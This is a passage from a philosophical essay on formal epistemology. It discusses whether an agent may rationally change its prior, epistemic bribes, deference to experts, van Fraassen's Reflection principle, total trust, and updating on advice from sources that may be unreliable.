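Ye suggests two ways that changing a prior could bring new information in ordinary life. The first relies on motivated reasoning research by Dan Kahan and colleagues, which Ye cites as showing that people are better at spotting flaws in reasoning that goes against their beliefs. Someone who adopted a new prior might therefore notice mistakes in the old one.

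Changing a prior seems most likely to help by the agent's own standards when it reveals mistakes that the agent would also recognise by its old standards, such as an error in arithmetic. Suppose Dan, who expects the future to be unlike the past, adopts Ann's prior. He will then find his old prior absurd, but he could have predicted that reaction before he switched, so by his old prior it is no evidence that anything was wrong. He will also be slower to notice flaws in Ann's prior, for the same reason that he is quicker to notice them in his old one.

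The second way is through motivation. A scientist who is neutral about a theory may realise that she would work harder to test it if she were confident it was true. Ye cites Aronowitz's *Exploring by Believing* (2021) for the claim that she may have to actually adopt the new outlook, because pretending would not motivate her enough. Aronowitz starts from the trade-off, studied in computer science and psychology, between acting on what one knows (exploitation) and trying to learn more (exploration). Aronowitz argues that beliefs can involve the same trade-off, and that it is sometimes permissible to hold a belief that looks less accurate on present evidence because it offers more opportunity to learn. Ye's proposal goes further in one respect, since a new prior also changes how the agent will interpret what it learns.

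A perfectly rational scientist would not need this kind of encouragement. If an experiment would settle whether the theory is true, someone whose credence is 0.5 expects it to eliminate a squared-error loss of 0.25, while someone whose credence is 0.9 expects it to eliminate only 0.09. As far as accuracy goes, confidence should make her less interested in the experiment. If it makes real scientists keener, that is presumably because they want to be proved right. They may also be able to motivate themselves without becoming more confident. *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement* (Lichtenstein 2021) describes "acceptance" as a commitment to use or develop a theory without necessarily believing it. A scientist who could motivate herself that way would get the experiment's results without giving up any accuracy.

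A reviewer raised a similar worry, asking Ye why we shouldn't just tell imperfect agents to become ideally rational if only such agents gain from changing their priors. Ye answers that it is still worth asking what these agents should do given that they can't become ideal, and calls this "second-best epistemology". The reviewer also pointed out that people often can't directly control their priors. Ye replies that they may be able to change them gradually through intermediate steps.

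These replies are reasonable for people, but they support a narrower conclusion than the God example suggests. An ideal agent can gain from God's offer because God can read its credences and rewards it for having particular ones. Where nothing responds to its credences, an ideal agent can look for flaws and run experiments without first changing its prior. Even for imperfect agents, Ye accepts that a change is pointless when there is little time left to learn, when most of the relevant evidence is already in, or when the same evidence will arrive whatever the agent believes.

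### Epistemic bribes

God's offer looks like a bribe, and philosophers had already been arguing about bribes of this kind. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, discuss an example by Hilary Greaves in which Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x. If Emily is certain of what she sees, she makes no error about the first child, but each of the others has a 0.5 chance of coming out, which gives her an expected loss of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, she loses 1 on that claim, but all ten children will come out and she can predict this perfectly, so denying what she sees lowers her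 expected total loss from 2.5 to 1.

Greaves took such cases to show that pursuing accuracy can conflict with what we ordinarily consider rational belief. Konek and Levinstein reply that we should judge the act of adopting a credence by its effects, but the credence itself by how well it fits the world. They use Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopper with a list and a detective who writes down what he buys. If the shopper buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. Beliefs are like the detective's record. If Emily wants only accuracy, taking the bribe is her best act, but the belief she ends up with will be irrational.

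Konek and Levinstein could therefore accept all of Ye's arithmetic and still deny that the change is epistemically rational. The agent does well to accept God's offer, but judged by its original prior, (1/3, 2/3) is a worse description of the world than (1/2, 1/2).

Carr doubts that separating acts from states works in every case. Joyce had defended a similar separation using Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a smaller, visible sum. On one standard view, you should take a pill beforehand that will make you leave the smaller sum, even though leaving it will be irrational when the time comes. Taking the pill and leaving the money are separate acts, so we can approve of one and criticise the other. But if you become certain that you'll do a handstand, your credence of 1 is coherent and matches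 the chance. We could criticise only the way you got there from 0.5, and Carr argues that we can't recommend a way of updating for its accuracy while condemning it as irrational.

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, thinks the trouble lies in adding up accuracy across different propositions. Berker uses Richard Fumerton's version of an example from Roderick Firth. An atheist scientist can get a grant from a religious organisation only by sincerely believing in God, and would use the money to discover many truths. Berker expects most people to agree that the belief would not be epistemically rational, however many truths it led to. Critics of utilitarianism say that it ignores the separateness of persons when it allows harm to one person for the benefit of others. Berker similarly objects that giving up the truth on one question to gain it on others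 ignores the separateness of propositions.

Ye's God example avoids this complaint because the agent gives up some accuracy about which world is actual in order to be more accurate about the same question later. This is morally more like a person enduring a painful dental visit than a doctor sacrificing one patient to save five others. But if the scientist's grant were for research into whether God exists, the scientist would still have no evidence for the belief when applying, and the belief would seem just as irrational.

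Evidentialists object that we should believe what our present evidence supports, whatever we might learn by believing something else. Ye first replies that the argument is for people who already think expected accuracy determines whether a change is rational. Ye also attempts a compromise, called "dynamic evidentialism". As an inquiry goes on, there is less left to learn, so an agent has less reason to depart from its evidence and does so less often. Ye compares this to a reinforcement-learning algorithm that tries random actions often at first and more rarely as it gains experience.

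The compromise is unlikely to satisfy an evidentialist, who objects to every departure, not just frequent ones. The downward trend isn't guaranteed either, because someone could make an offer like God's late in an inquiry. A more direct response is to reject evidentialism, as Schwarz (2025) does in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*. Schwarz argues that Hume was wrong to say that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence, and that "dynamic considerations" are relevant to epistemic rationality.

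### Endorsing the effects or the content

An agent can endorse a change of prior for its effects, meaning it expects something good to come from holding the new prior, or for its content, meaning it expects the new prior's probabilities to be more accurate than its own. Ye's agent endorses the change only for its effects. It is like Ann when someone offers her a fortune to take a pill that makes her too suspicious of coins, except that God offers the agent information instead of money.

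The agent would rather fool God into thinking it had changed its prior, if it could, because its expected total would then be −1/2 instead of −5/9. It would also have accepted if God had asked for (2/3, 1/3), or even (0.99, 0.01), because when it starts from even odds, learning the truth makes up for the expected loss from any change short of certainty. Since the agent would move in either direction for the same reward, it doesn't think the new prior is better.

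If God then breaks the promise and says nothing, the agent will see no reason to change back, because it now judges by (1/3, 2/3). By its original prior, it should have arranged beforehand for someone to restore (1/2, 1/2).

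## What does it mean to trust another's beliefs?

An agent that has to name the new probabilities in advance can't endorse another prior for its content, because it expects its current probabilities to be more accurate. But people often trust someone's beliefs before knowing what they are, and the accuracy argument doesn't cover that case.

Suppose Ann's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.5. This evening a forecaster will announce a credence of either 0.8 or 0.2, and Ann considers the two equally likely. She trusts the forecaster, so she thinks rain is 80% likely if the announcement is 0.8 and 20% likely if it is 0.2.

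If Ann keeps her credence of 0.5, she expects a squared-error loss of 0.25. If the forecaster's credence is 0.8, she expects it to have a loss of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and the same is true if it is 0.2. So before she hears the forecaster's credence, she expects it to be more accurate than her own. But she wouldn't adopt either number now, because she expects a fixed credence of 0.8 or 0.2 to have a loss of 0.34. The forecaster's credence does better than any fixed number because it tends to be high when rain is coming and low when it isn't.

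The size of the gain depends on how much the forecasts vary. If Q is the forecaster's credence and p is Ann's, Ann expects the forecaster to lose

$$E[Q(1-Q)] \;=\; p(1-p)-\mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

Here Q is always 0.3 away from its average of 0.5, so its variance is 0.09, and 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. A forecaster who was certain to announce 0.5 would be no help to Ann.

### The deference principle

What Ann thinks about the forecaster fits a simple formula, which we can call the deference principle:

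$$P(X \mid \text{the other's credence in } X \text{ is } q)=q$$

The idea comes from Haim Gaifman's work on experts in the 1980s. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, quotes Gaifman's definition of an expert as someone whose credence, once known, "will make the agent adopt it as his subjective probability". This definition makes expertise relative to an agent, so the forecaster is an expert for Ann if she would adopt the forecaster's credence on learning it, whether or not the forecaster is accurate.

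The principle describes Ann's conditional credences before the announcement, which are distinct from how she will react when she hears it. She might hear the number in a slurred voice, which would give her more information than the number alone, or she might fail to follow her plan. Ann can check what she now thinks about rain supposing that the forecaster says 0.8, but she can only predict how she will react. Some writers call the present attitude "endorsement" and reserve "deference" for the reaction. Endorsing another's beliefs in this sense is not yet endorsing a change to one's own prior, because Ann's prior already contains her plan for using the forecast.

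One person can defer to another who does not defer back. If the forecaster's credence is 0.8 and she learns that Ann's is 0.5, she will probably stay at 0.8, because Ann has seen no weather data. If we could trust only people who already shared our credences, trusting someone could never improve our credences.

We also cannot always rank advisers by whom we would follow when we hear two of them together, because an adviser who is useless alone can become decisive if he knows something about another adviser. Suppose three friends report on a hidden coin toss. Zoe names the wrong side 1% of the time and Yusuf 25% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Xavier says "heads" when Zoe is wrong and "tails" when she is right. If Ann hears Xavier and Yusuf, she follows Yusuf, because Xavier's answer is useless without Zoe's. If she hears Yusuf and Zoe, she follows Zoe. A consistent ranking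 would therefore put Zoe above Xavier. But if Ann hears Xavier and Zoe, and Xavier says "heads", she knows that Zoe is wrong and should believe the opposite of what Zoe said.

### Trusting one's future self

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational agent should treat its future self as an expert. His Reflection principle applies the deference principle to tomorrow's credences instead of a forecaster's. If you are certain that tomorrow you will be 25% confident of rain, you should be 25% confident today. If you aren't certain how confident you will be, today's credence should be the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

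An agent that expects to learn and condition as usual already meets this demand. Suppose Ann is about to toss her coin and is certain that she will see the result correctly and condition on it. Her credence that the coin is weighted will be 0.62 after heads and 0.29 after tails. Supposing that this credence will be 0.62 is then the same as supposing that the coin lands heads, and her present credence given heads is already 0.62.

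Counterexamples to Reflection arise when an agent expects its credences to change for reasons other than learning. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sorts them into six types. The best known is David Christensen's drug LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now that you will be able to fly. In William Talbott's example of forgetting, you are eating spaghetti tonight, and you know that eventually you will remember only that you have spaghetti for one dinner in ten. Your later credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1, but that is no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

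Briggs adds a case that comes close to a change of prior. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university where all the professors are voluntarists, who hold that belief can be a matter of choice. She expects that studying there would probably make her 90% confident that God exists. Reflection would require her to be 90% confident now, on the supposition that she will end up at 90%. But her enrolment is no evidence that God exists. She would have changed her standards, and expecting to adopt new standards is not a reason to trust them. The same is true of Ann if she expects to switch to Ben's prior before the toss. After heads, her credence in "weighted" would be 0.15. If she now supposes that it will be 0.15, she infers that the coin will land heads, and on that supposition her credence in "weighted" is 0.62. So she won't defer to her later self, even though that self will know more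 than she does.

Van Fraassen had defended Reflection with a Dutch book much like Lewis's. Suppose there is an even chance that you will take LSQ, and you are now 1% confident that you could fly after taking it. You sell a bookmaker a $1 bet that pays $100 if you can fly, and agree to refund him if you don't take the drug. If you do take it, you will gladly buy the bet back for $99, at a loss of $98. You also bet him $49 at even odds that you will take the drug. You end up $49 poorer either way.

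Few people would conclude that you ought to believe you can fly. Briggs's explanation is that the Dutch book against someone who violates Reflection exposes only "self-doubt", an agent's suspicion that it will fail to respond well to good evidence, whereas the Dutch book against someone who plans not to condition exposes a real incoherence. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) attributes the fault to the assumption that the agent is infallible in certain ways. Without that assumption, someone who conditions but violates Reflection faces no sure loss, but someone who updates by a different rule still does. So the Dutch book argument can survive as a defence of conditioning even if it fails as a defence of trusting one's future self.

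Briggs's repair, Qualified Reflection, applies only to an agent that is certain it will condition on true evidence. With some idealising assumptions (for example, that the agent knows its own present credences), the principle follows from the laws of probability, as in Ann's coin toss. Hardly anyone can be certain that they will condition on true evidence, but Briggs also shows that a nearly certain agent should nearly obey Reflection.

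In reply, van Fraassen (1995) compared most of the critics' cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens. He restated the principle so that it also covered vague opinions, and argued for it without Dutch books. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) describes the original principle as being about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. That seems right to careful readers of the counterexamples, but it means that an agent cannot use Reflection to determine which changes are favourable.

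### Lost information and bad judgment

Forgetting and LSQ both break Reflection, but they call for different remedies. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) separates trust in an adviser's information from trust in her judgment, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. A drunk forecaster with excellent data has only the information. A sober forecaster who doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds has good judgment but lacks a relevant fact.

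If the sober forecaster gives rain a credence of 5%, you shouldn't adopt that number, but you can still use her judgment by asking what she would think if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a "guru". For any set of credences P′ that the adviser might have,

$$P(H \mid \text{the adviser's credences are } P')=P'(H\mid E)$$

where E is the extra information you have and she lacks. When you have none, the formula reduces to ordinary deference.

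Elga amends Reflection by treating your future self as a guru, whose opinion you follow only after supposing that it has the evidence you have now. In the spaghetti case, your later self will be 10% confident that you ate spaghetti, but would be nearly certain if it had your present experience of the meal. Losing track of time is another kind of forgetting, and it needs a separate fix. Suppose you are 50% confident that a train will come, and you know that if it comes it will arrive in exactly an hour. You have no watch. After 55 minutes you will suspect that the hour has passed, and your credence that the train will ever come may have dropped to 40%. You can foresee the drop, but it gives you no reason to be less confident now. Elga's fix is to defer to what your later self would think if it knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed.

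Neither amendment helps with LSQ. The drugged self has all your information but reasons badly from it, so more information won't correct its opinion. For a related reason, Elga thinks that people rarely trust anyone's judgment completely. If your forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that she had gone mad. And even if she were perfect, you shouldn't be certain that you can identify a perfect forecaster.

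Most trust is therefore partial. Elga argues that if you regard someone as exactly as good as you at judging a question, her conclusion deserves the same weight as yours. Suppose you and such a friend watch a horse race, and each of you becomes equally confident that a different horse won. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, merely disagreeing with her would give you some evidence that you are the better judge, which Elga finds absurd. A rival view is that whoever assessed the evidence correctly may stick to their conclusion. That may be true, but you can't use it to find out which of you did.

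### Experts who doubt themselves

The deference principle also fails for some advisers whose judgment is excellent. Suppose Mia sees a blurred photograph of an animal that is either a hare or a rabbit. Given the photograph, the rational credence in "hare" is 0.9 if the animal is a hare and 0.2 if it is a rabbit. Mia knows this and always responds rationally, but she can't be sure that she does. So when the animal is a hare, her credence in "hare" is 0.9, and she gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that it should have been 0.2.

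Ann hasn't seen the photograph and gives each animal a probability of 0.5, but she knows how good Mia is. If Ann learns that Mia's credence in "hare" is 0.9, she can infer that the animal is a hare, and her own credence should go to 1. The deference principle would set it to 0.9. Mia can't make the same inference from her own credence, because she isn't certain that 0.9 is the rational credence.

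In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert "modest" if she is uncertain what her own credences are, and they explain why the problem arises with any modest expert. If you learn exactly which credences she has, you are certain that they are hers. She isn't certain of that, so you can't match her opinion on every question. If trust required the deference principle, you could never trust an expert completely while leaving open that she might be modest.

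One popular repair, New Reflection, uses the same device as Elga's gurus. Given that the expert has certain credences, you adopt the credences she would have if she learned that they were the expert's. Mia would then be certain of "hare" too, and she and Ann would agree. But New Reflection also counts some terrible advisers as experts. Suppose Max gives "hare" a credence of 0.2 when the animal is a hare and 0.8 when it is a rabbit. If Max learned that the rational credence is 0.2, he would infer that the animal is a hare, as Ann would, so New Reflection is satisfied. Yet if Ann let Max bet for her on which animal it is, he would pick the wrong one every time.

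Max also satisfies the averaging condition that comes with Reflection, because Ann expects his credence in "hare" to average 0.5, the same as her own. Mia doesn't satisfy it, because Ann expects Mia's credence to average 0.55. Yet whichever animal it is, Mia's credence is closer to the truth than Ann's, and Max's is further away. Ann expects a squared-error loss of 0.025 from Mia and 0.64 from Max.

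### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that to trust an expert is to prefer, for any decision you might face, that she make it with her credences and your goals. The alternative is to make it with the credences you have now. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on your beliefs, which they call total trust. For any quantity X and any number t,

$$E_{\text{you}}\big(X \mid E_{\text{expert}}(X)\ge t\big)\;\ge\; t$$

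Here E(X) is an estimate of X, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. In words, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, yours should be too. You don't have to match her estimate exactly, which leaves room for self-doubt.

Ann totally trusts Mia. Suppose some quantity has the value u if the animal is a hare and a smaller value v if it is a rabbit. Mia's estimate of the quantity is 0.9u + 0.1v if the animal is a hare and 0.2u + 0.8v if it is a rabbit. If Ann learns that Mia's estimate is above a threshold, and only the hare estimate is above it, she knows that the animal is a hare, and her own estimate rises to u, which is higher still. If both estimates are above the threshold, she learns nothing and her estimate stays at 0.5u + 0.5v, which is above Mia's lower estimate and so above the threshold. The calculation also works when v is larger than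 u.

A choice between two acts shows why total trust is tied to decisions. Suppose Mia has to choose for Ann, and let X be the amount by which the first act pays more than the second. Mia chooses the first when her estimate of X is zero or more. If Ann totally trusts her, Ann's own estimate of X in those cases is also at least zero, so she can't expect to lose by Mia's choice. The same reasoning applies when Mia chooses the second. Conversely, suppose total trust fails for some quantity, so that Ann estimates it at less than t even when she supposes that Mia's estimate is at least t. If Mia has to choose between a payment of that quantity and a fixed sum slightly below t, she will take the uncertain payment in cases where Ann would rather have the fixed sum. The theorem covers decisions among any finite number of options, but it assumes a finite number of possibilities.

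The reference to quantities matters because an agent can trust an expert about every individual claim, and even about every claim given another, when it shouldn't let the expert decide. Dorst and colleagues found such a case, which we can read as a bet on which of three horses won a race.

| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 | Estimated value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the bet pays | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
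| Agent's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert's, if horse 1 won | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| Expert's, if horse 2 won | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Expert's, if horse 3 won | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The expert would take the bet whichever horse had won, so the agent learns nothing from her acceptance and still expects to lose 0.26. Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust also requires the agent's credences to be a weighted average of the three sets the expert might have, which they are not. This requirement means you can't totally trust someone if you are certain that she is more confident of a claim than you are. If Ann knew that the forecaster would announce at least 0.6, she would have to be at least 60% confident of rain already. Trust can therefore give an agent a reason to want another's credences without giving it a reason to move its own in a direction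 it can predict.

### Trust and accuracy

You totally trust someone's estimate of a quantity, both above and below every threshold, exactly when you expect it to be at least as accurate as yours by every strictly proper score for estimates. Dorst and colleagues needed to include every such score because expecting the estimate to do better by squared error alone isn't enough for total trust.

A simplified version of an example that they credit to Richard Pettigrew shows why. Suppose Ann is 20% confident of rain, and a forecaster will assign rain a probability of 1 if it is going to rain and 0.4 if it isn't. Ann expects a squared-error loss of 0.16 from her own credence and 0.128 from the forecaster's. Now suppose someone offers Ann a bet that costs 0.3 and pays 1 if it rains. The forecaster would buy it in either case, so Ann expects to lose 0.1 if she lets the forecaster decide. Ann expects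 the forecaster's perfect accuracy on rainy days to make up for the errors on dry days when the measure is squared error, but not when it is the payoff from this bet.

The case for keeping one's prior used squared error to summarize many possible bets. But an agent may expect another's credences to do better overall across the range of prices and still have good reason not to use them at some prices. If it wants to hand over its decisions without knowing what they will be, it needs total trust.

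Most people are experts on only some questions, and you can limit total trust to those questions. If an expert is certain of her own expertise, total trust in her about everything is equivalent to Reflection. But you can totally trust even such an expert about rain without satisfying the deference principle.

| Forecast for rain | How likely Ann thinks this forecast is | Ann's credence in rain given this forecast |
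|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Ann thinks the forecaster is slightly overconfident when the forecast is 0.75. But if Ann learns only that the forecast is at least 0.75, her credence in rain becomes 0.76, because the forecast might be 1. The forecaster passes the test at the other thresholds too, so Ann would rather let the forecaster handle any bet on rain than rely on her own present credence of 0.5. You can prefer someone's beliefs to your own and still think you could improve on them. Ann's expected squared-error loss is 0.250 with her own credence, 0.170 with the forecaster's, and 0.168 if she hears the forecast and corrects it.

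### When the person deferring knows very little

These definitions assume that Ann already has a credence for rain given each thing the forecaster might say. Roussos doubts that we can reasonably expect this of non-experts, such as policymakers who rely on scientists. Suppose you open a weather app and are surprised to see a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. To condition on that report, you need prior credences that a hurricane would hit London and that the app would report exactly 30%. You may never have considered either. Even if you had, it seems odd that your ignorant opinions about hurricanes should determine how seriously you take the forecast.

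You could build the deference principle into your prior by stipulating that your credence in a hurricane, given a report of 30%, is 30%. Your response would then depend on the reported number in the right way, but you would still need a prior that covers every expert and every claim they might report on. The stipulation also leaves out other kinds of report, such as how likely flooding would be if the hurricane came.

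Roussos instead treats the report as a direct constraint on your new credences, an approach modeled on Richard Jeffrey's rule for experiences that change your confidence in something without making you certain. You set your credence in the hurricane to 0.3 and leave your conditional credences unchanged. If you thought your train had a 90% chance of cancellation in a hurricane and a 5% chance otherwise, your new credence that it will be cancelled is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.31. Roussos extends the approach to reports of conditional probabilities and to claims for which you had no prior.

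Roussos's model is a more realistic picture of how people use forecasts, but it loses part of what made deference attractive to a Bayesian. When Ann conditions on the rain forecast, her own prior explains why she should move to 0.8. In Roussos's model, the new credence comes from outside the agent's prior, and the agent's trust in the expert is an idealisation made for practical purposes. Roussos defends the idealisation by arguing that, even though real experts are imperfect, we can expect to do better by deferring to them than by keeping our ignorant credences.

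Disagreement remains a problem for both approaches. If one forecaster gives rain 0.8 and another gives it 0.3, Ann can't adopt both numbers, and Roussos concludes that no model of this deferential type can resolve the conflict. Agreement can also be hard to interpret. Suppose Ann starts at 0.5 and two forecasters each say 0.8. If the second simply copied the first, Ann should stop at 0.8. If they relied on independent evidence, each report multiplies her odds on rain by four, and she should end up at about 0.94. She can defer to each forecaster individually in both cases, so her trust in each one doesn't determine what she should believe after hearing both.

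## Does trusting another's beliefs commit an agent to changing its prior?

Suppose the rain forecaster, whose judgment Ann trusts, has written her credence on a card and sealed it in an envelope. A machine can scan the card and give Ann that credence without Ann ever seeing the number. There seems to be a good argument for using it:

1. Ann expects the forecaster's credence to be more accurate than hers (a squared-error loss of 0.16, against 0.25).
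2. So she would rather act on the forecaster's credence than on her own.
3. If the machine gave her the forecaster's credence, she would act on it.
4. So she should endorse the replacement.

The second step requires total trust, because a lower expected loss under one scoring rule isn't enough. Ann does totally trust the forecaster about rain, and the argument doesn't depend on the topic being rain. If she trusted someone this much about everything, including how to respond to new evidence, the same steps would seem to give her a reason to replace her whole prior.

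### A number and a description

The accuracy argument for keeping a prior appears to forbid this, because it shows that Ann should expect any number other than her own 0.5 to do worse. But it only covers numbers she can name. Let Q be the credence she would end up with, p her present credence, and X a quantity that is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Her expected loss is

$$E[(Q-X)^2]\;=\;p(1-p)+E[(Q-p)^2]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,X)$$

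The first two terms, Ann's uncertainty about rain and the penalty for moving away from her own credence, also appear in the accuracy argument. The covariance in the third term measures how far Q tends to be high when it rains and low when it doesn't. A fixed number has zero covariance with rain, so moving to it only adds the penalty. For the number on the card, which does vary with the weather, the penalty and the covariance are both 0.09, so Ann's expected loss is 0.25 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.16.

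If the card's number came from a spinner that lands on 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, Ann would see the same two numbers with the same probabilities. But the number's covariance with the rain would be zero and her expected loss would be 0.34, so the card is worth having only because its number is connected with the rain.

A lottery ticket works the same way. Anyone would swap their ticket for the winning one, but before the draw there is no particular ticket they would rather have. "The winning ticket" is a description, and the draw determines which ticket it refers to. "Whatever the forecaster believes" is also a description, so Ann can prefer it to her own credence while still preferring her own credence to either 0.8 or 0.2.

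"Ben's prior" can mean a particular function, the one that gives "weighted" a credence of 0.1, or it can mean whichever prior Ben turns out to have. Someone who had never met Ben could think well of his prior in the second sense without thinking well of any particular function that differed from her own.

### Opening the envelope

A conservative about priors can accept all of this and reply that Ann doesn't need the machine. She can open the envelope, read the number on the card and condition on it. Her credence in rain conditional on the number being 0.8 is already 0.8, so she ends up with the credence the machine would have given her, without changing her prior. According to *A new heuristic to update on the credences of others*, learning from a friend's credence is appealing because you benefit from the friend's research without doing any yourself.

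Reading the card is also never worse than copying it. Ann's expected loss from copying splits into two parts:

$$E[(Q-X)^2]\;=\;E\big[(P(X\mid Q)-X)^2\big]+E\big[(Q-P(X\mid Q))^2\big]$$

The first part is the loss Ann expects if she reads the forecaster's number and conditions on it. The second is the average squared correction she would have made to that number. If she defers to the forecaster exactly, she would make no corrections, so the two methods have the same expected loss. Otherwise, copying has a higher expected loss. A machine that copied all the forecaster's credences would also erase whatever Ann knows that the forecaster doesn't, such as where she parked her car.

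If Ann has no time to open the envelope, she should still use the machine, because an expected inaccuracy of 0.16 is better than 0.25. Afterwards she may notice that her credence is 0.8 and remember how she got it. She can then infer the forecaster's message, which is evidence about the card and supports a credence of 0.8 by her original prior. So she can go back to that prior and keep her credence of 0.8.

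### When hearing is not enough

Ann might trust the forecaster on more questions than they could ever discuss. A complete set of credences about thirty yes-or-no questions, including how the answers depend on one another, takes more than a billion numbers. Adopting the forecaster's opinions one at a time doesn't reliably work either. Suppose Ann thinks a football match has a 50% chance of cancellation if it rains and a 10% chance if it doesn't. She adopts the forecaster's credence of 0.8 in rain, which takes her credence in cancellation to 0.42. The forecaster then reports a credence of 0.6 in cancellation. If Ann adopts that number and keeps her credences in rain given cancellation and given no cancellation, her credence in rain rises to 0.85, and she no longer agrees with the forecaster about rain.

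She should hold both numbers fixed at once, but the forecaster's probability for rain and cancellation together could still be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. An ideal Bayesian would already have a credence for every combination of reports. A person who doesn't can ask the forecaster about each decision as it comes up, which also requires no change of prior. Copying the forecaster's beliefs becomes attractive when the forecaster will be unavailable.

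In that situation Ann needs the forecaster's way of learning as well as her conclusions. Suppose a barometer will read high or low tomorrow, while the forecaster is away. Ann knows that one reading means an 80% chance of rain and the other a 20% chance, but only the forecaster knows which is which.

| How Ann reads the barometer | Expected squared-error loss |
|---|---|
| By her own prior (0.5 after either reading) | 0.25 |
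| By the rule "low means rain" | 0.34 |
| By whichever rule the forecaster uses | 0.16 |

Ann should reject any particular new rule, but she should want the forecaster's rule, whatever it is. If the forecaster can tell her "low means rain" before leaving, she can condition on that and keep her prior. But some expertise is hard to put into words. A doctor may read scans well without being able to say how. An apprentice who could acquire the doctor's habits of judgment directly would have good reason to do so, whatever those habits turned out to be. Doing so would change how she responds to evidence she has not yet seen. Given her present prior, she endorses that change for its content, because she already believes that the doctor's habits fit the facts about scans. If someone could state those facts, she could get the same result by conditioning on them.

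Ann's prior may also contain no model of the forecaster. Like the person surprised by the hurricane forecast, she then can't condition on what she reads. For the same reason, she can't expect the card to be more accurate than her own credence, so the argument for the machine fails at its first step and she can't endorse the replacement.

In an intermediate case, Ann knows only that the forecaster's average loss over a thousand forecasts was 0.16. That is enough for her to expect the machine to improve her accuracy. She can't condition on the forecaster's announcements, because she has never worked out what to believe after each one, but she may still reasonably use the machine. She would not have this reason to use it if her prior were complete.

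### Advisers who may not be what they seem

Most advice comes with some doubt about the source. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model an agent who receives a message and an account of how the source generates messages. The account, σ, gives the probability of each message in each state of the world. The agent gives probability τ to the account being correct and the rest to an alternative account, ρ. After a message s, her credence in a state ω is proportional to

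$$\big[\tau\,\sigma(s\mid\omega)+(1-\tau)\,\rho(s\mid\omega)\big]\;p(\omega)$$

where p is her credence before the message. This is ordinary conditioning with doubt about the source included in the prior.

Their main example is a text message asking for money. A family member sends one with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. In both cases the message is twice as likely if the person is in need, so someone who completely trusted the source would draw the same conclusion from both. But a scammer would ask for money whether or not the person was in need. Suppose you start with even odds that the person is in need and a 1% chance that the text is a scam. If the text seems to come from a family member, your credence that they are in need rises to 0.66, and the chance of a scam is only 2%. If it seems to come from an acquaintance,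 your credence barely moves from 0.50, because you are now more than 98% confident that the text is a scam.

If an agent completely trusts the account she is given, a message affects her beliefs only through the ratios between its probabilities in different states. Noor and Yang call this property homogeneity. They prove that an agent who violates it, but satisfies their other conditions for Bayesian updating, behaves exactly as though she were mixing the stated account with one alternative. They also report an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in the account they received.

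Suppose Ann is 70% confident that the card comes from the forecaster, and thinks it otherwise comes from the spinner. If she reads 0.8, her credence in rain should go to 0.71. The deference principle fails, but she can still condition on what she reads. Her expected loss is 0.206 if she reads the card and 0.214 if the machine copies it. If she were less than 50% confident that the card was genuine, copying it would be worse than ignoring it, but reading it would still help a little.

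An agent who can doubt a source in this way doesn't need a new prior whenever she hears something surprising. Noor and Yang contrast her with Ortoleva's (2012) agent, who reconsiders her prior after a sufficiently unlikely observation. Whether an agent needs a new prior depends on what she had already thought of. If you already gave scams a probability of 1%, you only have to condition. If scams first occur to you as you read the text, adding them to your model replaces your prior, and your old prior doesn't determine how much weight to give them.

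Trust also changes with each message. In the model, an agent's trust in the stated account rises if its own prior makes the message more likely under that account than under the alternative. Suppose an adviser who examines the coin is supposed to be right 90% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that she is guessing. She reports that the coin is weighted. Ben, who had given that a credence of 0.1, lowers his trust in her from 70% to 46%. Someone who started at 0.9 would raise it to 79%. Neither has made a mistake, but if Ben's prior is bad, it will lead him to distrust many of the people who could have corrected it.

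Noor and Yang keep τ the same whatever the source claims about itself. They acknowledge that an agent could also treat the claim as evidence about whether the source is truthful. Ann would be wise to do this if a stranger offered to install his credences in her, since honest experts rarely make that offer.

### Why averaging does not solve the problem

Conditioning on the opinions of several advisers quickly becomes laborious. If five people each choose one of eleven numbers, there are 161,051 combinations of answers, and Ann needs a credence in rain for each. A simple alternative is to take a weighted average of everyone's credences, giving more weight to the better judges.

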